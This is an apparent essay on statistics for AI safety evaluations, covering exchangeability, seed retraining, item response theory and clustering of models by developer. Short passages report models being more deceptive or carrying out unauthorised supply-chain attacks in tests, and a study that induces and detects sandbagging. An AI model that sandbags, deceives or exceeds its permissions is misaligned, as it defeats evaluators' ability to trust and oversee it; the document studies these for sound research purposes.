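GPT-6 Astra and its relatives also show how quickly a process can change. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from people hired to provoke failures, and that it refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. GPT-6.1 then turned out to be more deceptive than its predecessor. Safety improved on some measures and worsened on others, so a researcher can't assume that safety problems shrink or grow at a steady rate.

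She could add a trend to her statistical model. Suppose the twelve language models came out one a month, and their rates vary by about 12 points around a straight line. The standard error of the slope would be 12.17/√143, or about 1 point a month, where 143 is the sum of the squared distances of the months from their average. She would be unable to distinguish a real fall of 1 point a month, or 12 points a year, from no change.

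If she extends the line six months past the last release, her estimate of the average rate has a standard error of

12.17 × √(1/12 + (18 − 6.5)²/143) = 12.2 points

This is more than three times 3.51, and it still depends on the straight line continuing. The smaller figure is appropriate only if the average rate doesn't change at all. Both figures could become useless if a developer changes its grading method in month 15.

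### Exchangeability given size, date and developer

The best reply to these objections concedes that language models are not all alike. The researcher claims only that those of the same size, date and developer are exchangeable. Her statistical model becomes

Yᵢ = α_d + β × sizeᵢ + γ × dateᵢ + εᵢ

where α_d is a separate level for each developer d, and only the remaining deviations εᵢ need to be exchangeable. This is Fisher's third step. It deals with the 1-in-15,400 pattern, because developer A's higher rates are now part of α_A and no longer count as chance. It also allows for a steady trend, and for a study that includes too many large products.

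Twelve language models are too few to support the reply. Fitting four developer levels, size and date takes six coefficients, which leaves six degrees of freedom to estimate the standard deviation of the deviations. If the deviations are normal, the relative error of that estimate is about 1/√(2 × 6), or 29 per cent. If the researcher lets the effects of size and date differ between developers, she has twelve coefficients for twelve rates. The fit is then perfect, with no degrees of freedom left to calculate a standard error.

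A modest target would be 20 degrees of freedom, which brings the relative error down to 16 per cent. To reach it for a claim about these four developers, she would need 26 language models. For a claim about developers in general, the number of developers matters more. Four developers give only 3 degrees of freedom for estimating how much developers differ, and a relative error of 41 per cent. To reach 20, she would need 21 developers, or 63 language models at three each. Few safety studies are that large. She may also lack a value for one of her predictors, because many developers of commercial systems don't publish the size of their language models.

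Even 63 would leave two problems. Sterba reports that survey statisticians criticised the model-based approach because a researcher who knows little about how units entered her study can easily leave out a relevant variable. Also, conditioning on size, date and developer doesn't correct for the absence of language models that a developer rejected. GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 have the same developer, nearly the same date and presumably a similar size, but differ in how they behaved in tests.

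### An item response study of 192 language models

Some analyses treat language models as draws from a population and still reach conclusions that hold up. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight sets of safety questions, with 5,255 questions in all. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates each candidate's ability together with the difficulty of each question. Here the candidates are language models, and a safe response usually counts as a correct answer. The chance that language model m answers question j correctly is

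P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

where θₘ is its ability and bⱼ is the difficulty of the question. The discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates language models just above that difficulty from those just below it.

The researchers assume a population when they estimate the aⱼ and bⱼ by marginal maximum likelihood. This method averages the probability of each language model's whole set of answers over a standard normal distribution of ability, which treats abilities as draws from that distribution. It then multiplies the results across language models, which treats the draws as independent. These are the first two of Fisher's steps. The third is missing because the statistical model has no term for the developer. Alibaba made 36 of the 192 language models, and the five largest contributors together made 100.

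A small experiment in the study shows how much the estimates depend on which language models are included. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the cohort of 192 language models into random halves, estimated each question's discrimination in both, and selected the 25 most discriminating questions from one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68 per cent. Because both halves came from the same cohort, future models could differ from it by more than the halves differed from each other.

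A few well-chosen questions can replace a long test, which is the study's most practical result. The researchers repeatedly used a random 75 per cent of the language models as a calibration group to choose the questions, then predicted the remaining models' scores on the full test. For "refusal strictness", the tendency to refuse requests whether or not they are harmful, 25 chosen questions gave a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random questions.

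This conclusion doesn't need abilities to be normal or independent. The split was actually randomized, so the held-out language models are a random sample of the cohort, and the result is close to a design-based claim about existing models. But a typical split puts about 27 of Alibaba's 36 models in the calibration group and 9 in the test group, so the short test mostly has to predict models closely related to those that helped to choose the questions. The researchers could test how well it works for a new developer by holding out all of one developer's models at a time, and for future models by holding out the most recent ones. In their online summary, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say that future models will need their own calibration.

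Their test for sandbagging relies more heavily on exchangeability. Sandbagging means deliberately performing differently under evaluation, and the researchers produced it by telling language models to be as cautious as possible because they were being tested. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They set the threshold at the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary language models, so that the test would flag about 10 per cent of them. If a new language model is exchangeable with the 171, it is equally likely to take any of the 172 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 17 is 17/172, also about 10 per cent. This calculation does not assume normality. But if a developer has trained the new language model in an unusual way, it could show an improbable pattern without sandbagging, and the rate of false alarms could be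 much higher.

The researchers also found that performance on the eight sets falls into about three groups, which account for 77 per cent of the variance between language models. Scores on two sets of harmful requests correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a set of harmless requests that merely look dangerous. These figures describe the 134 language models in that analysis without assuming a wider population, but release decisions are again a problem if the figures are used to infer what training does to language models. Suppose that two scores are unrelated among everything that developers train, and that a developer releases a language model only if its total is above average. The two scores will then correlate at −0.47 among the released language models, because one that does badly on one score has to do well on the other to pass. The correlations in the study are stronger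 than this, and a language model that refuses everything would do well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones. So the trade-off is probably real, but its strength before release can't be measured from public products.

The study's conclusions about individual language models are the safest, because they compare each model with itself. The researchers matched responses from 16 commercial access points with earlier responses and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct language models. At one access point, the responses to 33.6 per cent of the questions in a truthfulness test differed from those given two months earlier, though the researchers expected ordinary variation of about 2 per cent. This indicated that the product had changed while its name stayed the same. Detecting the change required repeated testing of that one product, and the other language models in the cohort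 didn't have to be a sample of anything.

For the researcher with twelve language models, the most defensible claim about a process is that these four developers, over a stated period and under their current release rules, release products with an average unsafe rate of about 29 per cent. This claim requires exchangeability only within each developer, which she can defend if she knows of nothing that distinguishes the products she tested from that developer's others. The standard error of 3.51 is wrong for this claim because it includes the lasting differences between the four developers as chance variation. A claim about released products in general would require many more developers. She can't get a usable standard error for what training produces before release from twelve public products.

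## Retraining with new seeds: a process that can be sampled

Released language models are hard to treat as draws from a process because outsiders can't run the process again. A researcher who has the training recipe can produce more models from the same process by changing only the random seed and training again. The seed sets the starting values of the weights and the order of the training texts. It may also control dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

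Suppose developer A shares the recipe for its first language model, which has an unsafe rate of 40 per cent. The researcher trains it five times with new seeds and measures rates of 37, 39, 40, 41 and 43 per cent. The mean is 40, the sample variance is 5, and the standard error is √(5/5), or 1.0 point. With 4 degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent interval runs from 37.2 to 42.8. The estimand is

θ = E[L(S)]

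where S is a randomly drawn seed and L(S) is the unsafe rate of the language model that it produces. In words, θ is the average over all seeds for this one recipe.

If the software accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, those seeds form a sampling frame. Drawing five at random makes the inference design-based, with a finite population correction too close to 1 to matter. In practice, researchers often choose a favourite number such as 42. This does little harm, because nobody has a reason to expect 42 to produce a safer language model than 43, so exchangeability is easy to defend. However, training ten models and reporting only the best five would badly bias the results.

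The estimand is much narrower than "language models". The standard error of 1.0 doesn't cover developer A's other recipes, or the same recipe with more data. Suppose all twelve recipes in the example vary between seeds as much as this one, and the runs are independent. Then the standard error of the 29 per cent, as an estimate of what these twelve recipes produce on average, is √(5/12), or 0.65 points. It was 0.18 for the twelve existing language models, and 3.51 if their recipes were themselves independent draws from a wider population. Retraining replaces an assumption about seeds with data, but it provides no evidence about recipes beyond those retrained.

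### The MultiBERTs

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, fills in missing words, and researchers use it mainly to analyse text. Thousands of papers have reported on it, often using a single published checkpoint, so their findings could be due to chance in one training run. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all 25 checkpoints. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips.

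How much the results varied between seeds depended heavily on the measure. On a test of identifying which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, accuracy was similar across the 25 runs, at 62.6 per cent plus or minus 1.2 points. Gender bias on the same test was measured as the correlation, over 60 occupations, between how the system treats male and female pronouns and the actual share of women in each occupation. That correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one checkpoint could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

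Sellam and colleagues couldn't simply divide the standard deviation between runs by √25, because all the runs answered the same test items, and an unusually easy set would raise every score together. When the score is an average over items, the variance of the estimate is

σ_S²/n_s + σ_X²/n_x + σ_SX²/(n_s n_x)

for n_s seeds and n_x items. Here σ_S² is the variance between seeds, σ_X² is the variance between items, and σ_SX² covers items that are hard for some runs and easy for others. More seeds shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one as it was.

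Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates all of this by resampling.

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw test items in the same way, as many as the test contains, and use this one set of items for every seed.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn seeds on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 results around the original estimate approximates the error of that estimate.

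To compare two recipes, the researcher calculates the difference between their averages in every repetition. If each language model from the second recipe started from a checkpoint of the first, the models are paired, and she uses the same drawn seeds and items for both recipes. A seed that produces high bias then raises both averages, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. If the two sets of runs are unrelated, she draws their seeds separately but still uses the same items. She uses the share of repetitions in which the difference is zero or has the wrong sign as a one-sided p-value.

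Fine-tuning also depends on random seeds. Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun systems on top of each BERT checkpoint, which gave 125 systems for the original recipe. They averaged each set of five before resampling, so the units are still the 25 pretraining runs.

Their main result concerns a treatment for gender bias. They trained each of the 25 checkpoints for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a difference of −0.162 with a p-value of 0.001. The ranges of bias scores for treated and untreated checkpoints overlap, so comparing one treated checkpoint with an unrelated untreated one could easily have made the treatment appear to increase bias.

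They then asked whether using the swapped text from the start of training works better. This required 25 new, unpaired runs. Bias was lower by another 0.064, but the p-value was 0.132. Resampling only the seeds would have given a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations 0.053. If the resampled differences are roughly normal, these p-values imply standard errors of about 0.057 for the full method, 0.027 for seeds alone and 0.041 for occupations alone. A researcher who considered only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. More training runs would have helped little, because most of the uncertainty came from having only 60 occupations.

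The proof behind the method covers scores that are averages over test items, but a correlation is not such an average. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for measures like this one, and for a correlation that is plausible in large samples. The method needs many seeds as well as many items. With three seeds, one repetition in nine would draw the same seed three times. The variance that comes from seeds would be a third too low on average, which makes that part of the standard error about 18 per cent too small.

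Even this project didn't quite sample the process that produced the original BERT, because Google's original training data was no longer available and the team changed some settings. The original checkpoint beat all 25 new ones on one of ten standard tests and did worse than all of them on two others. If it came from the same distribution as the new ones, it would have a 2 in 26 chance of ranking first or last on any given test, so we would expect about 0.8 such results in ten tests. Three is some evidence that the distributions differ, though the two tests where it ranked last are closely related and hardly count as separate evidence.

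### Smaller seed studies since then

Few researchers can afford 25 runs of a large language model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used five runs per source of randomness. They trained language models with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The standard deviation of the loss between runs was 0.0082 when they changed both the starting weights and the data order, 0.0076 when they changed only the starting weights, and 0.0072 when they changed only the data order.

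If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which fits earlier findings that even a tiny disturbance early in training produces most of the variation between finished language models. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a relative error of about 1/√8, or 35 per cent, so these three estimates are too uncertain to rank the sources or to show that their effects overlap.

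The absolute size is more informative. Combining several language models lowered the best achievable loss from an estimated 3.43 to 3.34, a gain of about eleven times the standard deviation between runs. Seeds are a minor concern for an effect of that size. This may not hold for unsafe answers, since the MultiBERTs had similar accuracy but very different bias, so a safety researcher needs to measure the variation between seeds on her own test.

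Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested whether language models do better on a set of benchmarks when the word frequencies in their training documents are close to those in the benchmarks. They trained models of two sizes on two document collections, choosing the documents in three ways, and used only three seeds for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 36 training runs. With the smaller size and one of the collections, the matched documents gave an average accuracy of 62.49 per cent on the targeted benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between seeds. Randomly chosen documents gave 58.85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

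The paper calls these results "descriptive observations" because there are only three seeds, then reports that t-tests give p-values below 0.005 for every comparison of the new method with the two others. These statements don't fit together well, because there is nothing to test if the results only describe the 36 runs. A test makes sense if the results are about what each recipe produces on average, and in that case the three seeds are a real sample.

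The p-value is less well supported. The difference of 3.64 points in the figures above has a standard error of √(0.26²/3 + 0.56²/3), or 0.36, so it is about ten standard errors from zero. But the test has only about 3 degrees of freedom, and the exact "below 0.005" depends on the runs being normally distributed. A randomisation test on these six runs, like the one on six checkpoints, can't give a p-value below 0.05. The data still strongly suggest a real effect in these recipes.

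The study used the seeds 42, 1234 and 7777 for all three methods, so its runs could be paired by seed. But runs with the same seed share only that number, whereas the MultiBERTs pairs shared a fully trained checkpoint. The language models also see different documents from the first training step, so there is much less reason to expect their results to be correlated. The t-test treats the runs as independent, which is the safer choice.

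A recipe must also specify whether the selected documents are fixed. The main experiment fixed them, so its standard deviations don't include variation from random selection. When the researchers kept the training seed at 42 and drew the documents again, accuracy on the targeted benchmarks varied by up to 0.56 points, about as much as it did between training seeds. New documents disturb training just as a new data order does, so the 0.56 probably includes much of the ordinary variation between runs. For a claim about random selection in general, adding the variances from document selection and training seeds could therefore count that ordinary variation twice. Changing both the documents and the training seed in each run would avoid the problem.

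### Averaging over seeds or choosing the best one

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to comparing recipes this way. He regards the seed as a setting that researchers should tune, like the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Of 85 language-processing papers that mentioned random seeds, he judged 48 to use them in risky ways. Half of these used one fixed seed, and the other half varied only the seed to get a distribution of scores for comparing systems.

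His argument against the second practice depends on the aim. Someone who wants to compare the best language model that each architecture can produce should search for good seeds, because an average over seeds includes many runs nobody would use. Someone who wants to compare two architectures in general should vary all the settings, because changing only the seed gives "a small biased slice" of what an architecture can produce.

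For claims about architectures, Bethard is right, and Kim and colleagues give a good example in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. With the usual amount of regularisation, which discourages a language model from fitting its training data too closely, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter one. After they tuned regularisation separately for each size, larger models did better. A researcher who had kept the usual setting and run 25 seeds of each size could have reported the wrong conclusion about size with a tiny standard error.

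The objection fails for a claim about one fixed recipe, because the slice is then the whole population. Bethard allows for this in a footnote, where he accepts varying only the seed if nothing else can vary.

To follow his advice and sample all the settings, the researcher also has to choose a distribution for each one, which she doesn't have to do for seeds. If she draws learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.01, about 9 per cent fall below 0.001, but if she draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, half do. The two choices can lead to different averages and even different winners. Either choice supports a design-based standard error, but only for the distribution she chose, so she has to report that distribution.

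Tuning the seed differs from tuning a setting such as the learning rate. A developer who learns that high learning rates make training unstable can use this knowledge next time, but Bethard admits that there is no intuitive explanation of why one seed would beat another. Seed 42 may produce the safest of five language models, but it will probably have no advantage after a small change to the data. Choosing a seed is therefore more like keeping the best of five random draws than finding a good setting.

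Developers may still release the best of several training runs, and then the average over seeds is the wrong estimand for their products. Suppose true unsafe rates are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 40 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer trains five times and releases the safest model. The expected rate of the released model is 40 − 1.16 × 2, or 37.7 per cent. A researcher who then retrains once with the same recipe should expect 40 per cent, and shouldn't take the difference as a sign that the recipe has changed. Keeping the best of five is part of the developer's procedure, so to study that procedure she would have to repeat all five runs each time. When a developer can afford only one run, there is no such choice, and the seed is a nuisance to average over.

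### Populations made from one language model

Full retraining takes so much compute that some researchers create variants by methods that need less. PopulationLM, a tool for psychological experiments on language models, applies dropout to one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, so each random choice gives a slightly different network. The researcher treats these networks as a group of participants.

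Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, study larger collections of language models. They put the same questions to every language model, turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the language models' responses are on average. A standard technique then places the language models on a map, called the "data kernel perspective space", with similar ones close together. They use this map to predict an unknown property of one language model from its neighbours. Their theory treats the language models as independent draws from one distribution, but they test it on three very different collections.

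| Collection | What differs between its members | What the variation can tell us about |
|---|---|---|
| PopulationLM's variants | Which parts of one trained network are off | How far a behaviour depends on particular parts of that network |
| 550 "models" with added texts | A statement placed before every question to one language model | How such statements change that language model's answers |
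| 50 adapters | The 500 question-and-answer pairs used to fine-tune one language model | What fine-tuning on this kind of data does to that language model |
| 58 public language models | Many things, none of them assigned at random | Those 58 language models |

The 550 models are all copies of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a language model from Meta, each with a statement added to its prompt. Half of the statements describe Ronald Fisher's achievements in statistics, and half describe his involvement in eugenics. Helm and colleagues predict how often each copy will answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?". This is a reasonable demonstration of the map, and the predictions improved with more copies and more questions. But one language model with 550 prompts is still a single unit in any study of language models. Dividing a standard deviation by √550 gives a small standard error, but it applies only to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat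 and statements like these.

PopulationLM has the same limitation. The researcher can use dropout to make a thousand variants in an afternoon, and her standard error will shrink accordingly, but they all come from one training run, so if that run had an unlucky seed, it will affect all of them. Dropout could be a fair substitute for retraining if it produced a similar spread of behaviour. She could test this by applying dropout to one of the 25 MultiBERTs and comparing the spread of its variants with the spread across all 25.

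The adapters, all added to the same LLaMA model, come closer to retraining. Helm and colleagues drew each adapter's training data at random, and 25 of the 50 received some material on a topic they had labeled sensitive. The map could separate the two groups, and ten questions about the sensitive topic separated them about as well as fifty about unrelated topics. A researcher can defend treating the 50 adapters as independent draws if her claim is about fine-tuning this one model on such data.

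The assumption of independent draws is doubtful for the 58 public language models, since many are fine-tuned or merged versions of others in the collection. With enough questions, a model's neighbours on the map predicted its toxic and biased language better than its known family relations did. That result is useful for these 58 models, but a new developer's model might have no close neighbours on the map.

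### From the tested recipe to the one that matters

Researchers who run many seeds usually do so on a small language model, because they can't afford to retrain the large one they care about. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, provide a way to describe what is missing. They define the effect of a change a, such as adding safety data, on an outcome y under a recipe ψ as

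τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(∅) is the outcome without the change. They count the seed as part of the recipe, so their averages cover only the randomness that nobody controls. If we leave the seed out of the recipe, the averages run over seeds as well, and τ becomes the kind of difference that the Multi-Bootstrap estimates.

The formula contains ψ because the effect can differ between recipes. More seeds make the estimate for the tested recipe more precise, which König and colleagues call statistical validity. External validity depends on the gap between the tested and target recipes, and seeds provide no information about that gap.

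The gap can easily be the larger problem. Suppose the effect of safety data varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 4 points, and measurements of the effect on a single recipe vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2. Twenty measurements on one recipe give a standard error of 2/√20, or 0.45 points. Using that estimate to forecast the effect for a different recipe from the same collection gives a typical error of √(16 + 16 + 0.2), or 5.7 points. Four seeds on each of five recipes would reduce this to √(16 + 3.2 + 0.2), or 4.4, with the same number of runs. Both forecasts assume that the target comes from the same collection as the tested recipes, which is doubtful if the target is a hundred times larger.

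König and colleagues cite successes and failures of forecasting from small language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several studies found that such forecasts fail when the mix of training data changes, and another found that small-scale tests of which data to use can become unreliable when other training settings change. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, so researchers can't study them in smaller models. If only large language models can carry out a dangerous task, a small model retrained with 25 different seeds will look safe every time.

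Running the experiment on the large language model but with a treatment that takes less compute creates a different problem. Researchers who study whether language models leak private data often fine-tune a finished model on that data several times, instead of including it once in the original training. König and colleagues argue that this tends to exaggerate the leakage, because language models usually forget examples that appeared only once early in training. The estimate may be precise and correct for fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure leakage from the original training. They call this a threat to construct validity.

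They conclude that experiments on small language models can't show by themselves whether their results hold at a larger scale, so someone has to run larger experiments to check. A developer about to train a large language model will pay for such a run anyway, so it could publish its forecast of the unsafe rate beforehand and the measured rate afterwards. After several such runs, outsiders could use the forecast errors to estimate the gap between small-scale and large-scale results, which they can't estimate from small models alone, however many seeds are used.

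## Counting related models: families, developers and copied training data

Training runs are independent when a researcher draws their seeds separately, but no one ensures independence among the language models that developers release. Developers start from each other's weights, train on overlapping text and adopt methods that worked elsewhere, so the second language model from a family usually adds less information than the first. The standard error of 3.51 in the twelve-model example does not account for this dependence. Accounting for it can raise the standard error to 6.45 or lower it to about 1, depending on which developers the claim covers.

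### How language models come to resemble each other

The most closely related models share a base model. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each of 1,018 public language models gives to the same 10,000 text passages, and used these probabilities to measure distances between the models. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Meta's Llama-3-8B have Llama 3 in their names, and the nearest is practically a copy.

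Shared data can have a similar effect without shared weights. In the same study, the ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma-2b, a Google language model for programming, are all programming models from other developers. They presumably learned from much the same public code.

Developers also use distillation, in which they train one language model on the outputs of another. This can pass behaviour from one company's models to another's even if the companies never share weights. Developers who share neither weights nor data may still use the same methods. If several of them reward refusals in the same way, their models' unsafe rates could be similar.

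The broadest evidence on the result comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). For each pair of language models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 language models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 language models, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for guessing.

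Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to see which pairs agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. For two language models of average accuracy, the regression predicts 60 per cent agreement if they come from different companies and 62 per cent if they come from the same one. For two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74 per cent. A researcher who tests only the leading systems of several companies may therefore have a less varied sample than the list of names suggests.

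Part of this agreement may be an artefact. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessers. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and two accurate models that both answer such a question correctly would count as sharing an error. I doubt these effects explain all of the agreement, since they wouldn't explain why sharing a company or an architecture affects it.

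A researcher can't use these percentages directly in a standard error for unsafe rates, because two language models could make all the same mistakes on history questions and still refuse different requests. She needs the correlation between the unsafe rates themselves, which she has to estimate from her own data. She also has reason to be careful about how she scores the responses, because Kim and colleagues found that a language model judging other models' answers overstates the accuracy of those less accurate than itself, in some cases especially those from its own company. If developer A's language model decided which answers were unsafe, the gap between A and the other developers could be partly an effect of the judge.

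### The correction for four developers

In the twelve-model example, the resemblance within developers is easy to see. To measure it, the researcher calculates the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between developers. The four developers' averages (44, 24, 14 and 34) have a variance of 166.7. Some of this would exist even if the developers didn't differ, because an average of three language models whose rates have a variance of 16 has a variance of 16/3, or 5.3. Subtracting it leaves 161.3 between developers. With the 16 within developers, the total is 177.3, and the intraclass correlation is

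ρ = 161.3 / 177.3 = 0.91

The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance of the mean. For m language models from each developer, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.91 = 2.82

Dividing 12 by 2.82 gives an *effective sample size* of 4.3. For a claim about developers in general, the twelve language models carry about as much information as 4.3 independent ones, and the standard error is √(177.3 × 2.82/12), or 6.45 points. Similarly, Berk and Freedman's 100 correlated probation decisions were equivalent to about 43 independent ones.

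A shorter way to get the same number is to divide the standard deviation of the four averages, 12.91, by √4, which gives 6.45. With four averages there are 3 degrees of freedom, so the 95 per cent interval is 29 ± 3.18 × 6.45, or about 8.5 to 49.5 per cent.

Multiplying the original standard error of 3.51 by √2.82 would give only 5.90. The 3.51 is based on a variance of 148.0, which is too low here because it treats the twelve rates as having 11 independent degrees of freedom. A researcher who corrects a published standard error with a design effect can make this mistake without noticing, and the mistake matters when there are only a few groups.

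The correction also shows that once she has tested a few language models from each developer, she would gain more precision in the next month of testing by adding developers than by adding models from the same ones. Testing 30 models from each of the four developers instead of three would lower the standard error only from 6.45 to about 6.36, while testing twelve models from twelve different developers would give about 3.84.

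### Clusters or strata

Earlier, the same twelve rates and the same four developers gave a standard error of 0.91, because the researcher had held a separate lottery among each developer's eight language models. That design made the developers strata, whereas here they are clusters. The teaching notes *Complex surveys II* point out that a group is a cluster or a stratum only because of how the sampling treats it. In a study without a lottery, the choice depends on whether untested developers belong to the target.

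The 30-point gap between A and C adds no uncertainty to a claim about only A, B, C and D, just as it added none under the four lotteries. It does add uncertainty to a claim about developers in general, because the study could have included E and F instead of A and C. The gap is the best available indication of how much that would have changed the average.

| What the 29 per cent describes | Developers are | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
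|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 existing language models of these four developers | Strata | 0.91 | 26.9 to 31.1 |
| What these four developers tend to release | Strata | 1.15 | 26.3 to 31.7 |
| What developers in general tend to release | Clusters | 6.45 | 8.5 to 49.5 |

The 1.15 figure is valid only if each developer's products are exchangeable, and the 6.45 figure only if the developers themselves are, which is harder to defend for four famous companies.

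Without the finite population correction, the standard error rises from 0.91 to 1.15. The researcher may reason that a process could go on producing language models forever, so she should not reduce the standard error for having tested three out of eight. Removing the factor 1 − 3/8 gives √(4 × (8/32)² × 16/3), or 1.15, and she may think this allows for everything the process could have produced.

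Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, showed that this shortcut works for a simple random sample under a simple superpopulation model, and for a random sample of clusters with a random sample inside each, but not for a stratified sample. Graubard and Korn (2002), in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*, used data from three large American health surveys and warned again that dropping the correction from a stratified formula isn't enough.

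The stratified formula contains only the variance within each developer. Removing the correction makes those four terms larger, but it doesn't add a term for the differences between developers. So a standard error of 1.15 is right for a process in which the same four developers keep their average levels and their equal shares of the market, and only the individual products vary. If the process could also have changed the shares, so that each of the 32 products was equally likely to come from any of the four developers, the standard error would be about 2.3. If the process could have produced other developers altogether, the standard error would be 6.45.

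We can also split the variance of 41.67 behind the 6.45 into two parts. The first, 0.83 (the square of 0.91), comes from testing only twelve of the 32 language models. The second, 40.83, is 98 per cent of the total and comes from the 32 being only one outcome of the process. *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference* notes that many statisticians assume the sampling fraction is small enough for the second part not to matter, and cites Korn and Graubard's warning to check this first.

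Graubard and Korn also found that with cluster sampling, the standard design-based formulas can greatly underestimate the variability of a superpopulation, even if the survey includes only a tiny fraction of the final units. Suppose five developers have 1,000 language models each, and a researcher randomly draws four developers, then three models from each. She tests only 12 of the 5,000 models, or 0.24 per cent, but the finite population correction still matters because she has sampled four of the five developers. With the rates in the example, the design-based standard error is 3.07, which is correct for the 5,000 models, but the standard error for the process that produced them is 6.45. In this design, dropping the correction gives the right standard error for the process, consistent with the 1998 result.

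### Why four clusters are too few

Most statistical software offers "cluster-robust" standard errors, which allow the units in a group to be correlated without the researcher having to specify how strongly. For a simple mean, the formula adds up each cluster's deviations from the overall mean, squares the totals, and divides their sum by n²:

V = (1/n²) Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} eᵢ)²

The deviations of developer A's three rates from 29 are 11, 15 and 19, which add up to 45. The totals for B, C and D are −15, −45 and 15. The squares of the four totals add up to 4,500, so the standard error is √4,500/12, or 5.59.

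This is lower than 6.45 because each developer pulls the overall mean towards itself, which makes its own deviations too small. With forty developers the effect would be slight, but with four, each one accounts for a quarter of the mean. Kennel and Valliant, in *Robust variance estimators for generalized regression estimators in cluster samples*, report that the standard variance estimators for a common survey estimator are often too small in cluster samples, and that the resulting intervals miss the true value too often. They adjust for how strongly each observation pulls the fit towards itself. In the example, this means dividing each squared total by 1 − 1/4, which gives 6.45 again.

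Researchers use a multiplier of 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval when there are many clusters, but with 3 degrees of freedom it should be 3.18. Using 1.96 with the uncorrected standard error of 5.59 percentage points gives an interval from 18.0 to 40.0 per cent. If developers' averages are normally distributed, such an interval contains the true mean only about 81 per cent of the time, although the software reports it as a 95 per cent interval.

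Even the corrected standard error is a rough estimate, because it is calculated from only four numbers. Under the same normal assumption, the data are compatible with a true standard error between 3.7 and 24. The t distribution accounts for this uncertainty on average, which is why the interval is so wide, but it can't account for a fifth developer that is nothing like the other four.

Keough (2026) met the same difficulty in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*. Four inexpensive language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) simulated psychiatric patients from 120 demographic groups and filled in questionnaires, including one on depression scored from 0 to 24. Each model responded 30 times for each group under each of two ways of presenting the patient, which gave 28,800 responses in total. Keough compared the scores with those from a large American health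 survey.

Keough used the average for each combination of language model and demographic group as the unit of analysis. Counting 28,800 units instead would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. The averages aren't independent either, because each language model appears in 120 of them. Allowing for clustering by language model and by demographic group made the standard errors 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but none of the main comparisons with the survey changed sign or lost significance.

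That last result is weaker than it sounds, since a cluster-robust standard error is unreliable with only four clusters, one for each language model. The pattern in the individual results is more convincing because all four models exaggerated depression in all nine groups that could be compared with the survey.

For differences between racial groups, Keough judged that four clusters were too few for a trustworthy interval for language models as a class, and gave none. The study's intervals describe only the four language models tested, and it reports each model's estimate separately. The figures for Black and White patients show why this was a good decision. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the simulations, they scored 0.13 points lower, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.01, so the four models taken together did not reproduce the difference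 found in the survey.

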